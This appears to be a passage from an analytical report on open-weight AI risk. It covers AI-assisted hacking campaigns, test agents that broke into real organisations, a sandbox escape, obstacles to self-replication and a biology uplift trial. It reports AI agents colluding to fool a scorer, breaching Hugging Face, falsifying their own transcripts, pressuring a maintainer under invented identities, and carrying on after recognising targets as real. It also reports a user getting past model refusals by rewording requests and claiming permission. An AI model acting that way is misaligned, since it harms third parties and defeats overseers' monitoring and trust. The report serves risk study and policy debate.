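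| Plex, for streaming one's own films | Early August | From 17 October | Yes, number unknown | Machines secretly mining cryptocurrency or relaying traffic |
| Brotli, for unpacking compressed web data | 21 October | Yes, according to US authorities | Few public details | None reported |
| GitLab, for storing and building code | 12 October | Yes, including on Alpine Linux | None confirmed | A rebuilt server and reset passwords at Alpine |

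Plex had published its fix more than two months before the attacks, which began a day after a researcher publicly described the flaws. The attacks relied on owners who hadn't updated and hardly required a frontier model.

Alpine Linux, a project that makes a version of Linux, can't tell whether an attack on its GitLab server succeeded. The attacker crashed parts of the server eight times and got partway through the exploit in four of those crashes. The attacker also downloaded Alpine's own GitLab software, apparently to tune the exploit to it. Alpine found no sign that the exploit worked, but a successful attempt would not have caused a crash, and some of the logs were gone. The number of confirmed compromises is therefore a minimum. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project first installed the wrong version, and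 that its next upgrade also lacked the fix, which was in a different component. Even experienced programmers can believe that they have fixed a flaw when they haven't.

### Hackers using DeepSeek

The best-documented use of an open-weight model in real attacks began on 17 October. The security company CrowdStrike found that a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. The hackers relied mostly on a DeepSeek model, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

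The attackers ran the model inside ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model a command line and other hacking tools. A main agent assigns tasks to planning and working agents, which record what they learn in a shared store. If one route fails, the agents try another. A human operator picked the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could run more than 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

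CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told a news site that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes organisations where it had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

Many of the methods were old. The operator attacked a Greek government body by giving the agent a 2022 directory from the organisation's mail server. The directory contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agent used them to forge an administrator's pass and read people's mail. The agent did not need to find a new flaw, and changing the keys would have stopped the attack.

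CrowdStrike's findings don't establish that the campaign depended on open weights. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to its models as a service, and CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". If the hackers used the service, a closed DeepSeek model would have worked just as well, and DeepSeek could have cut them off. The company could not have done so if they ran downloaded weights on their own machines.

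Price may have mattered more to them. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates the UK's AI Security Institute calculated in July, that much use would cost about $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Two hundred intrusions of that size would cost roughly $3,300 with V4-Pro or $240,000 with Opus 4.5. A government could afford either, but the difference would matter to a small criminal group.

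ARTEX has spread much as open weights do. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so hackers who lose access to one model can try another. Microsoft found a second China-linked group, Storm-0940, using ARTEX. In several cases, the group went from first targeting to privileged cloud access in under three hours. CrowdStrike also found ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which it attributed to an individual in China.

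Google's investigators have seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August. One of them, Rohit Nambiar, called the attackers in Google's cases unsophisticated and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, said the techniques hadn't changed and that attackers still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. This supports the view that models mainly speed up familiar hacking. The added speed can still do harm, because a defender who used to have days to notice an intruder may now have a few hours.

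In a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the security company Kaspersky could compare manual and automated work by the same attackers. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After installing an AI-driven tool, they took over the accounts that control the whole network in three to four days. Stealing passwords from several machines and copying a database took less than an hour. The comparison is rough because nobody knows why the attackers waited, but the time they saved came after the break-in and had little to do with writing exploits.

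### A beginner with closed models

Low-skilled attackers have also succeeded with closed models. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS got a copy of his working files. His prompts were often vague, and the models did most of the work of finding exposed services, identifying likely flaws, writing exploit code and collecting the data. He also carelessly edited his CV, which included his full name, on a hacked machine.

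The models' safeguards barely slowed him. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request in milder terms and repeated that he had permission to test the systems. Uren concludes that a model can't tell legitimate security work from crime without information about who is asking and why.

This is better evidence about beginners than any of the laboratory tests, although we can't tell from one man's success how many others tried and failed. Because he didn't need an open model, the case also lowers the marginal risk of one that is no more capable than the two models he used. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own computer. Nobody has tested that, but the AI Security Institute found that a different open model, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Opus 4.5 in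 a long simulated attack.

The developers of closed models can at least cut off such a customer. How much harm that prevents depends on how quickly they notice the misuse, and this hacker had already broken into 14 companies.

Experienced criminals use AI for the more routine parts of an attack. In late November the security firm CloudSEK found an exposed server belonging to a partner of the ransomware group Rhysida. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks*, the partner had used OpenCode, an open-source AI coding agent, to scout targets, build tools and keep track of the work, while people decided whom to attack. The stolen files, some of them from schools and healthcare organisations, included identity documents and bank details. The article doesn't name the model behind OpenCode, so it is unclear whether that model was open-weight.

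### How investigators recognise AI

Investigators often discover an attacker's use of AI because the attacker was careless. Vapor Panda's control server intermittently exposed its tools and transcripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The man in Addis Ababa left his files on somebody else's computer, and Rhysida's partner left a directory open to the internet. Transcripts are strong evidence because they contain the attacker's instructions and the model's replies.

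Without such a find, investigators have to rely on indirect signs, such as the program's speed and the name "ARTEX" that it leaves in files and accounts. Google saw ARTEX set off 27 recorded events in 23 seconds, but an ordinary script can work that fast. A hacker could also remove the name and slow the program down, so these signs mostly help identify hackers who haven't tried to hide their use of ARTEX.

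People describing an attack also tend to take evidence that AI helped with one part as evidence that it helped with the rest. Dream found signs of AI tools on the server used in the firewall attacks, but it has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) nevertheless describes an "AI-assisted" exploit chain. CrowdStrike couldn't identify the second model Vapor Panda used, even with transcripts.

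Public cases probably understate the use of open models, because someone who runs one on a private machine leaves no records with anyone else, while a closed model's developer keeps records and sometimes publishes what it finds. Companies that report AI attacks may also overstate them, since many sell protection against such attacks. Neither CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda nor the main news account of it cited confirmation from a victim or a government. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. The increase may reflect both more attacks and investigators having learned to recognize ARTEX.

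### What defenders did with the same models

Defenders got early access to the strongest models of 2026, mostly by invitation. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to search their own systems. OpenAI gave vetted researchers GPT-5.6 Sol through its Daybreak programme, and its Patch the Planet initiative helps maintainers of free software.

The discovery of PHP2Shell shows what such programmes can do. A vetted researcher found a way to exploit flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first, which gave the maintainers time to write a fix. Most attackers heard about the flaws only a day before the fix came out. But the flaws didn't stay secret for long, and at least one attacker seems to have known about them by 17 October.

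The number of flaws that Glasswing's members find is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is, because it doesn't count repairs. A company with a large security team that receives a thousand reports may repair every flaw, while the same number of reports might delay PHP's 15 staff and contractors in making the most important repairs.

Some developers have tried to eliminate whole classes of software flaws before anyone can exploit them. In October Anthropic said that it had checked more than 100 widely used software libraries with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what a written specification requires. It said this found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. Sundararajan, who works in the field, points out that a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, and that people still have to check whether the specification describes what the program is meant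 to do.

Developers of open models can give defenders a head start too. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, Ding and Anderson report in Business Standard. Moonshot scaled down Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before releasing it, which may help explain why the model did so badly in Hacktron's test.

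Defenders not covered by such a programme can end up worse equipped than the attacker. Hugging Face was in this position in July, when OpenAI's agents broke in. According to the article *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, a closed model's safeguards hindered the company's response, and it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Yet closed models had helped the man in Addis Ababa because he claimed to have permission. Nobody knows how common either mistake is, but both count against the claim that safeguards keep strong models in the right hands.

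Hugging Face's experience supports keeping some capable open models available, but it doesn't show that the newest ones must be open. A developer could also vet companies in advance and lift the restrictions for them during an emergency. This would work for a firm that had applied before the attack, but a school or small business probably wouldn't have applied, and might not have anyone who could run an open model either.

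### Who gains when everyone has the model

If attackers and defenders have the same model, the number of flaws left for attackers to exploit depends largely on whether both sides find the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that the model could find. Over three months, attackers find 30 of them, while defenders search harder and repair 60. If each side finds a random selection, the defenders will miss about 12 of the attackers' 30. If both sides find the easiest flaws first, the defenders will have repaired all 30.

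Several teams found the same two PHP flaws within about two months, which suggests that different searchers' findings overlap a lot. This helps defenders who search first, because each flaw they fix is likely to be one an attacker would have found. It also means that a finder can't count on keeping a flaw secret for long. Taking three months to write a fix may have been safe when only a few experts could find the flaw, but it may not be now.

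A patch protects only those who install it. Wiz found that the number of internet-facing machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67 percent in the first week, but that nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one vulnerable machine. An attacker can still get into an organisation that has patched all but one of its servers. Progress was slower across the whole internet. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports, citing the scanning company Censys, that more than 50 million servers were exposed and over half of them were still unpatched in mid-November.

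Many owners had no easy way to update. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions that PHP no longer supports. The Czech programmer Ondřej Surý helped prepare fixes for some older versions. Other owners were running PHP without knowing it, inside a firewall or another product, and had to wait for the manufacturer to update it. On 28 October the Dutch government's cyber security centre was tracking 757 products. It had confirmed that 218 were vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

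For flaws with a published demonstration exploit, CrowdStrike (2026) found that 88 percent of the attacks it saw in the first half of the year came within 48 hours of the exploit's publication. An organisation that installs updates every week would often be too late. Attackers who can copy such an exploit need less help from a model. As models get better at building exploits from fixes, which GLM-5.3 did for Firefox, attackers will depend less on published demonstrations.

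Wider access therefore helps the owners of software that updates itself, and companies that run their own code and can repair it the same day. GitLab, for example, repaired its hosted service before it disclosed the second of its October flaws, while customers running their own copies had to update them themselves. Wider access helps attackers against old equipment, abandoned programs and organisations without technical staff. For someone who never updates, it makes little difference whether an exploit takes two days or two months to build, but the number of people able to attack matters more. Small organisations used to get some protection because skilled hackers had better uses for their time, and that protection weakens when one operator can direct agents against many targets at once.

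The balance may also change over time, as Lambert expects. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in October that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months, and he expected their situation to get worse before it improved. He advised security chiefs to ask their boards for help with the basics rather than with AI. His estimate assumes that defenders can catch up while the models keep improving, which nobody has yet seen.

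### Counting the losses

The number of disclosed flaws has risen sharply. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) reports the researcher Jerry Gamblin's calculation that the first 100,000 entries in the main public catalogue took 18 and a half years and that 2026 produced another 100,000 in 322 days. That is about 50 percent more than the 66,000 that the response teams' association FIRST had forecast for the whole year. Another PHP flaw, which researchers found with a frontier model, followed in November, with no known attacks at the time. Google had earlier found that attackers had used only 0.23 percent of the year's disclosed flaws. If that share held, they would have used about 230 of the 100,000.

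The published accounts of October and November give the number of requests, machines and organisations, but not the total money lost. Any total would have to include ransoms, repairs, lost business and the cost of closing services as a precaution. The cost of espionage would be even harder to estimate, because a foreign ministry may lose nothing from having its mail read until a negotiation goes badly months later.

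A total would also need a baseline, because Rhysida might have robbed many of its 2026 victims without AI. The group began operating in May 2023 and attacked the British Library that year, long before open models could do much of this work. To find out what AI added, a researcher would have to compare the number of victims, the speed of the attacks and the size of the losses before and after the group adopted its coding agent. The researcher would also have to know which model the group used to determine what open weights added.

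## Evidence on loss of control and what open weights add to it

The fear of losing control of AI is about harm that nobody asked for, unlike the attacks of October 2026, in which hackers used models to get other people's mail, money or computing power. Such harm became much less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real organisations or people. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results.

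### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test that asks a model to exploit a given flaw in a program and hand in a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and transcripts. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the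 public can use.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without exploiting anything, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the text.

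Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer, which led to the break-in. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in answers or other agents' work, though the investigators had no time to check this closely.

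The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's scorer checked only the hidden text, so they could have earned full marks days earlier by submitting what they already had.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in, although the written reasoning of many shows that they realised it was unethical and outside their task. A few refused. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, as if that agent had the authority to approve it.

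### Tests at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional target and told them that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests, and they mistook the real computers they found for part of the exercise.

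The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published one, which ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

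Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That describes the test model fairly well, but it is generous to Opus 4.7, which continued attacking a company it had identified as real. OpenAI has since disclosed a similar mix-up, in which one of its models attacked a real website because the fictional target happened to have the same name.

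Unlike in these cases, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to see what they could do with the tools available to a real attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

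In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.

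AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, and most of its runs covered other tests and models, so neither figure indicates how often agents do such things in ordinary use. But the behaviour isn't confined to a few tests. METR has compiled 44 cases from leading AI companies in which agents defied the people using them, escaped from a test or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

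### Overzealous cheating or an aim of its own

All these agents were pursuing a task that somebody had given them, even if dishonestly. But the argument that AI could cause human extinction usually requires a system that has an aim that outlasts its task, hides this aim from people, and resists attempts to switch it off.

The Hugging Face agents come closest on the first of these. Each had a limited budget, but agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to others, so their projects continued. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. These agents were still serving a group that had formed to cheat on a test, but collecting access without a particular use for it is the kind of behaviour that people who fear a takeover have long predicted.

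By contrast, the evidence suggests that the agents did not resist shutdown. Several ended or ruined their own runs to gather information for the rest. One was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but it appears to have done so after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. A group can still persist when individual agents don't preserve themselves, if others carry on the work.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts. In every case they saw, the agent reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But people read the same records, so the technique would work on them too. AISI's agent did try to deceive people in order to solve its exercise.

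The fact that the agents were only doing their tasks is limited reassurance, because Bengio argues that an assigned task can be enough to make a capable system resist being switched off. The July attack is good evidence that agents can persist and override their own objections, but much weaker evidence that models could carry out a plan against humanity, which would have to continue for months or years while people looked for it. These agents made little effort to hide from people, got in one another's way, and spent days attacking a company over a check that did not exist.

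The investigation also had limits. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their agreement with the company also left out the two questions that matter most for the extinction argument: how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

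### Closed models that nobody was watching

Opponents of restriction can point out that nearly all these incidents involved closed models run by their developers or official testers. A ban on publishing weights would have prevented none of them. It might have made one worse, since Hugging Face used an open model to respond to it.

Keeping the weights closed also didn't ensure that anyone was monitoring the agents. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the first security alarm in July didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Ciaran Martin, the first head of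 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored."

Loss of control may also be most dangerous on a developer's own computers, because the most capable models are there, along with the chips to run them and the software to train their successors. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Rules about publishing weights would not address loss of control inside a developer's own systems.

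Supporters of restriction can answer that the developers acted quickly once they noticed the problem, even though they were slow to notice it. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and added monitoring to its tests. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alarm. If the weights had been public, each organization could have shut down its own copies but not anyone else's.

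OpenAI's later experiments suggest that much of a model's safety can come from outside its weights. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. It also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight, so the monitoring might do less well against something new. Anyone who downloads a model has to supply such protections themselves, and some people won't.

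Several of the defences that limited the harm did not depend on who held the weights, and would work just as well against an open model. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. The public registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package about an hour after it was uploaded. A volunteer declined to accept suspicious code.

Both readings are right. Closed weights did not prevent the first attack, but they let OpenAI make sure that the same model could not carry out a second. An open model with the same tendency would stay in use after the tendency became known. If a model attacked an outsider once in 23,500 runs, the rate in Anthropic's review, a million runs would produce about 43 attacks. The developer of a closed model could lower that rate for all users after the first few attacks, while the rate for an open model would fall only as users added protections or moved to a better version.

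### What Kimi K3 did

The one widely reported case involving an open model is weaker than most accounts of it suggest. Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 independently, using testing software that AISI gives away (Insurance Journal, 2026). AISI did not run the test, but news outlets reported in August that the model had broken out of a testing environment belonging to the institute, and Ding and Anderson repeated this in November.

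AISI disputed the story at the time. Its spokesperson called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). AISI did test Kimi K3 itself, together with CAISI, but in a separate evaluation of the model's hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

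The network settings in Frontier's test accidentally allowed connections to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kimi K3 found the connection, downloaded the files behind the test and searched them for the answers, but did not attack anyone. OpenAI lists looking up answers on public websites among the simple and common forms of cheating by AI models, so this was a milder form of what the agents did in July on a far larger scale.

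The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes that the American models were unreleased or had some of their safeguards switched off, whereas Kimi K3 behaved this way in the form that anyone can download. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, takes the more worrying view that Kimi K3 lacks the internal restraints of its rivals. Establishing that would require giving several closed models the same test, with the same accidental opening, and seeing how many left it alone. The summer's other incidents suggest that some of them would also use the opening.

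The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that the strength of OpenAI's model didn't matter, because "lots of models could have done the same thing." He names Kimi K3, a free model, and says nothing can stop its users. He is right that Moonshot can't enforce safeguards on other people's copies. His claim that many models were capable enough is doubtful for July, given how badly Kimi K3 did on Anthropic's exploit tasks, though GLM-5.3 was much better at such work a month later. OpenAI expects open models to be about as capable as its agents soon.

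### Whether a model could spread by itself

To spread without human help, a model would have to obtain a copy of its weights, find computers that can run them, install itself there, and keep paying for the computing power or stealing it. In AISI's controlled tests of skills needed for self-replication, models' success rates rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. But these tests measure the skills separately, and outside them a model would have to combine the skills while server owners notice strange bills and banks block suspicious payments.

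Open weights remove one obstacle to a model copying itself, because it can download its weights from a public website instead of having to steal them from its developer's guarded servers. As a hypothetical example, if copying took four steps and a model had a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. If the first step were certain because anyone can download the weights, the figure would be about 22 percent. Shutting down every running copy would not prevent the model from being run again, because the files would still be on thousands of disks.

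Hardware is a harder obstacle to overcome. To produce each token, the chips have to read billions of weights, and they can do this at a useful speed only if the weights are in fast memory attached to them. Tom's Hardware estimates that GLM-5.3's weights take up 306 gigabytes and that the model needs about as much again to keep track of a long piece of work. A high-end gaming card has around 32 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141. Tom's Hardware suggests a cluster of eight H200s, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent.

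GLM-5.3 could not run on the neglected laptops and home routers that an ordinary computer worm can infect by the million. Each independent installation would need a powerful server, usually in a data centre and usually with an owner who needs it for other work. Renting one for a year would cost about $260,000, which the model would have to earn or steal. One cluster can run many agents at once, so a few such servers could support a sizeable group, but they would be much easier to find than a million infected laptops.

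A model could use a hosting company instead of running its own cluster. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, generating 100 million tokens for a single user on a rented cluster would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token hacking run through a provider at $46 with the older GLM-5.2. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because most of the tokens in such a run are text that the model reads, which is cheaper than text it writes. Even so, using somebody's hosting account would be far cheaper for a runaway agent than renting chips. But the hosting company could close the account, as the developer of a closed model could. To avoid that risk, the agent would need independent computing, which is expensive and conspicuous.

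It is uncertain how long hardware will remain an obstacle. People can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, though this lowers its quality somewhat, and smaller models keep getting better. Qwen 3.6, Uren's example of an open model that a hacker could use, already runs on a user's own computer. If a model of that size gained the abilities of GLM-5.3, far more machines could run a model that capable.

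People might also provide the hardware. A criminal group, a government, or an enthusiast with enough money who thought AI systems ought to be free could run GLM-5.3 on their own cluster. The need for hardware is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a model spreading by itself than to a person setting one loose and keeping it running. In late 2026, a person doing this deliberately is the more realistic possibility, and open weights contribute more to it.

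### Studying the behaviour from outside

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can find dangerous behaviour only in models that they can examine. In the July investigation, for example, Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model behind most of the attack and had to work from transcripts. OpenAI said that its own researchers no longer had access to the model either. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

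Anyone with enough computing power can already run Kimi K3. Another team could repeat Frontier's test and change the instructions or network settings to find out what makes the model cheat. It could also retrain a copy to see whether the cheating stops, or examine the model's internal computations as it runs. The team wouldn't need Moonshot's permission, and Moonshot couldn't remove an embarrassing result.

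But outsiders could not have worked out from weights alone why the agents behaved as they did in the July attack, which is the main question about it. OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. It thinks, for example, that agents learned to contact one another because it had taught them to work in teams on other tasks. Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' weights but not the full record of how they trained them, so an outsider could observe such behaviour in an open model without being able to say where it came from.

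Scale is another difficulty. There were more than a thousand July agents, some ran for days, and together they did things that single agents probably could not have done. Few universities could afford to recreate that. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing just to analyse what had happened, and OpenAI paid for it.

Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, told Cybernews that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. A developer can train a better version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it, and an agent's tendency to cheat may be hard to train out of any version.

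Developers of closed models could offer many of the same opportunities. AISI got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters switched off and discovered behaviour it had never seen before. But companies can refuse such access, as both developers did in September. Researchers can study open weights without a company's permission, which is the best argument for open weights as a research tool. The argument applies less to the newest dangers, because open models trail the best closed ones by several months.

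Wider study also carries a risk, because anyone who tests whether a model will attack outsiders has to make sure that it can't reach any. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which have more experience of this than almost anyone, all got it wrong within a few months, and Frontier left a connection open by accident. If hundreds of laboratories ran similar tests on a capable open model, some of them would make the same mistakes.

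## Biological weapons as a route to catastrophe

Everything the agents did in the summer of 2026 happened on computers, and people could stop most of it by locking accounts, deleting files and shutting models down. Some people who think AI-aided hacking is manageable for that reason still want to restrict open weights, because they fear that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon and start an epidemic, which nobody could stop by those means.

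The fear that AI will lead to biological weapons attacks is mostly about human attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. The danger it describes is that models make planning and troubleshooting easier for people who already intend harm.

### Why a pathogen is unlike a software flaw

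Maintainers can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours, but Amodei worries that vaccines against an engineered virus would take years. An exploit also harms only those who run the vulnerable software, whereas a contagious disease spreads beyond the people the attacker first infects. One successful biological attack could therefore do more damage than many thousands of break-ins.

Waiting for evidence is risky with biological weapons. Lambert could check his prediction about hacking against the events of October because attacks are frequent and most do limited damage. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would provide little evidence about the danger, and the first clear sign of it might be a catastrophe.

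Making a biological weapon takes far more work than developing a software exploit. GLM-5.3 could try an exploit on a copy of Firefox repeatedly until it succeeded, whereas somebody trying to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and each failure can set them back weeks. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* relays a Guardian report in which specialists say that information alone is not enough. Governments can also tighten control of the materials whether or not they restrict model weights, and the United States recently introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

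So a lot depends on how far a model can help someone past the practical obstacles, which is hard to learn from written tests.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

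Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, so the result doesn't suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. After seeing how few had completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes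 a moderate hindrance, no effect, and more than a doubling.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills ten million people is one in 1,000 without AI. Multiplying that chance by the trial's ratio of 1.4 would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. Using the ends of the interval instead, the change would range from 2,600 fewer expected deaths to about 16,000 more. The trial measured separate laboratory tasks, so it doesn't justify applying its ratio to real attacks, but even a modest effect could matter a great deal if it carried over.

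The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study also made some of the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory stocked with materials, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to join the steps into one project or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed such a project without more expertise or resources.

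For most of the trial, the best models available included Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3; GPT-5 arrived in the seventh week. The trial therefore can't show what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable worst-case estimate even for its own time. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

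How much newer models would help depends on why these models helped so little. If the main obstacle was manual skill that people learn by doing, better advice may not change much. But the research groups SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models could remove that obstacle. Both explanations could be true, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models that would show how much each one matters.

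### Anthropic's two thresholds

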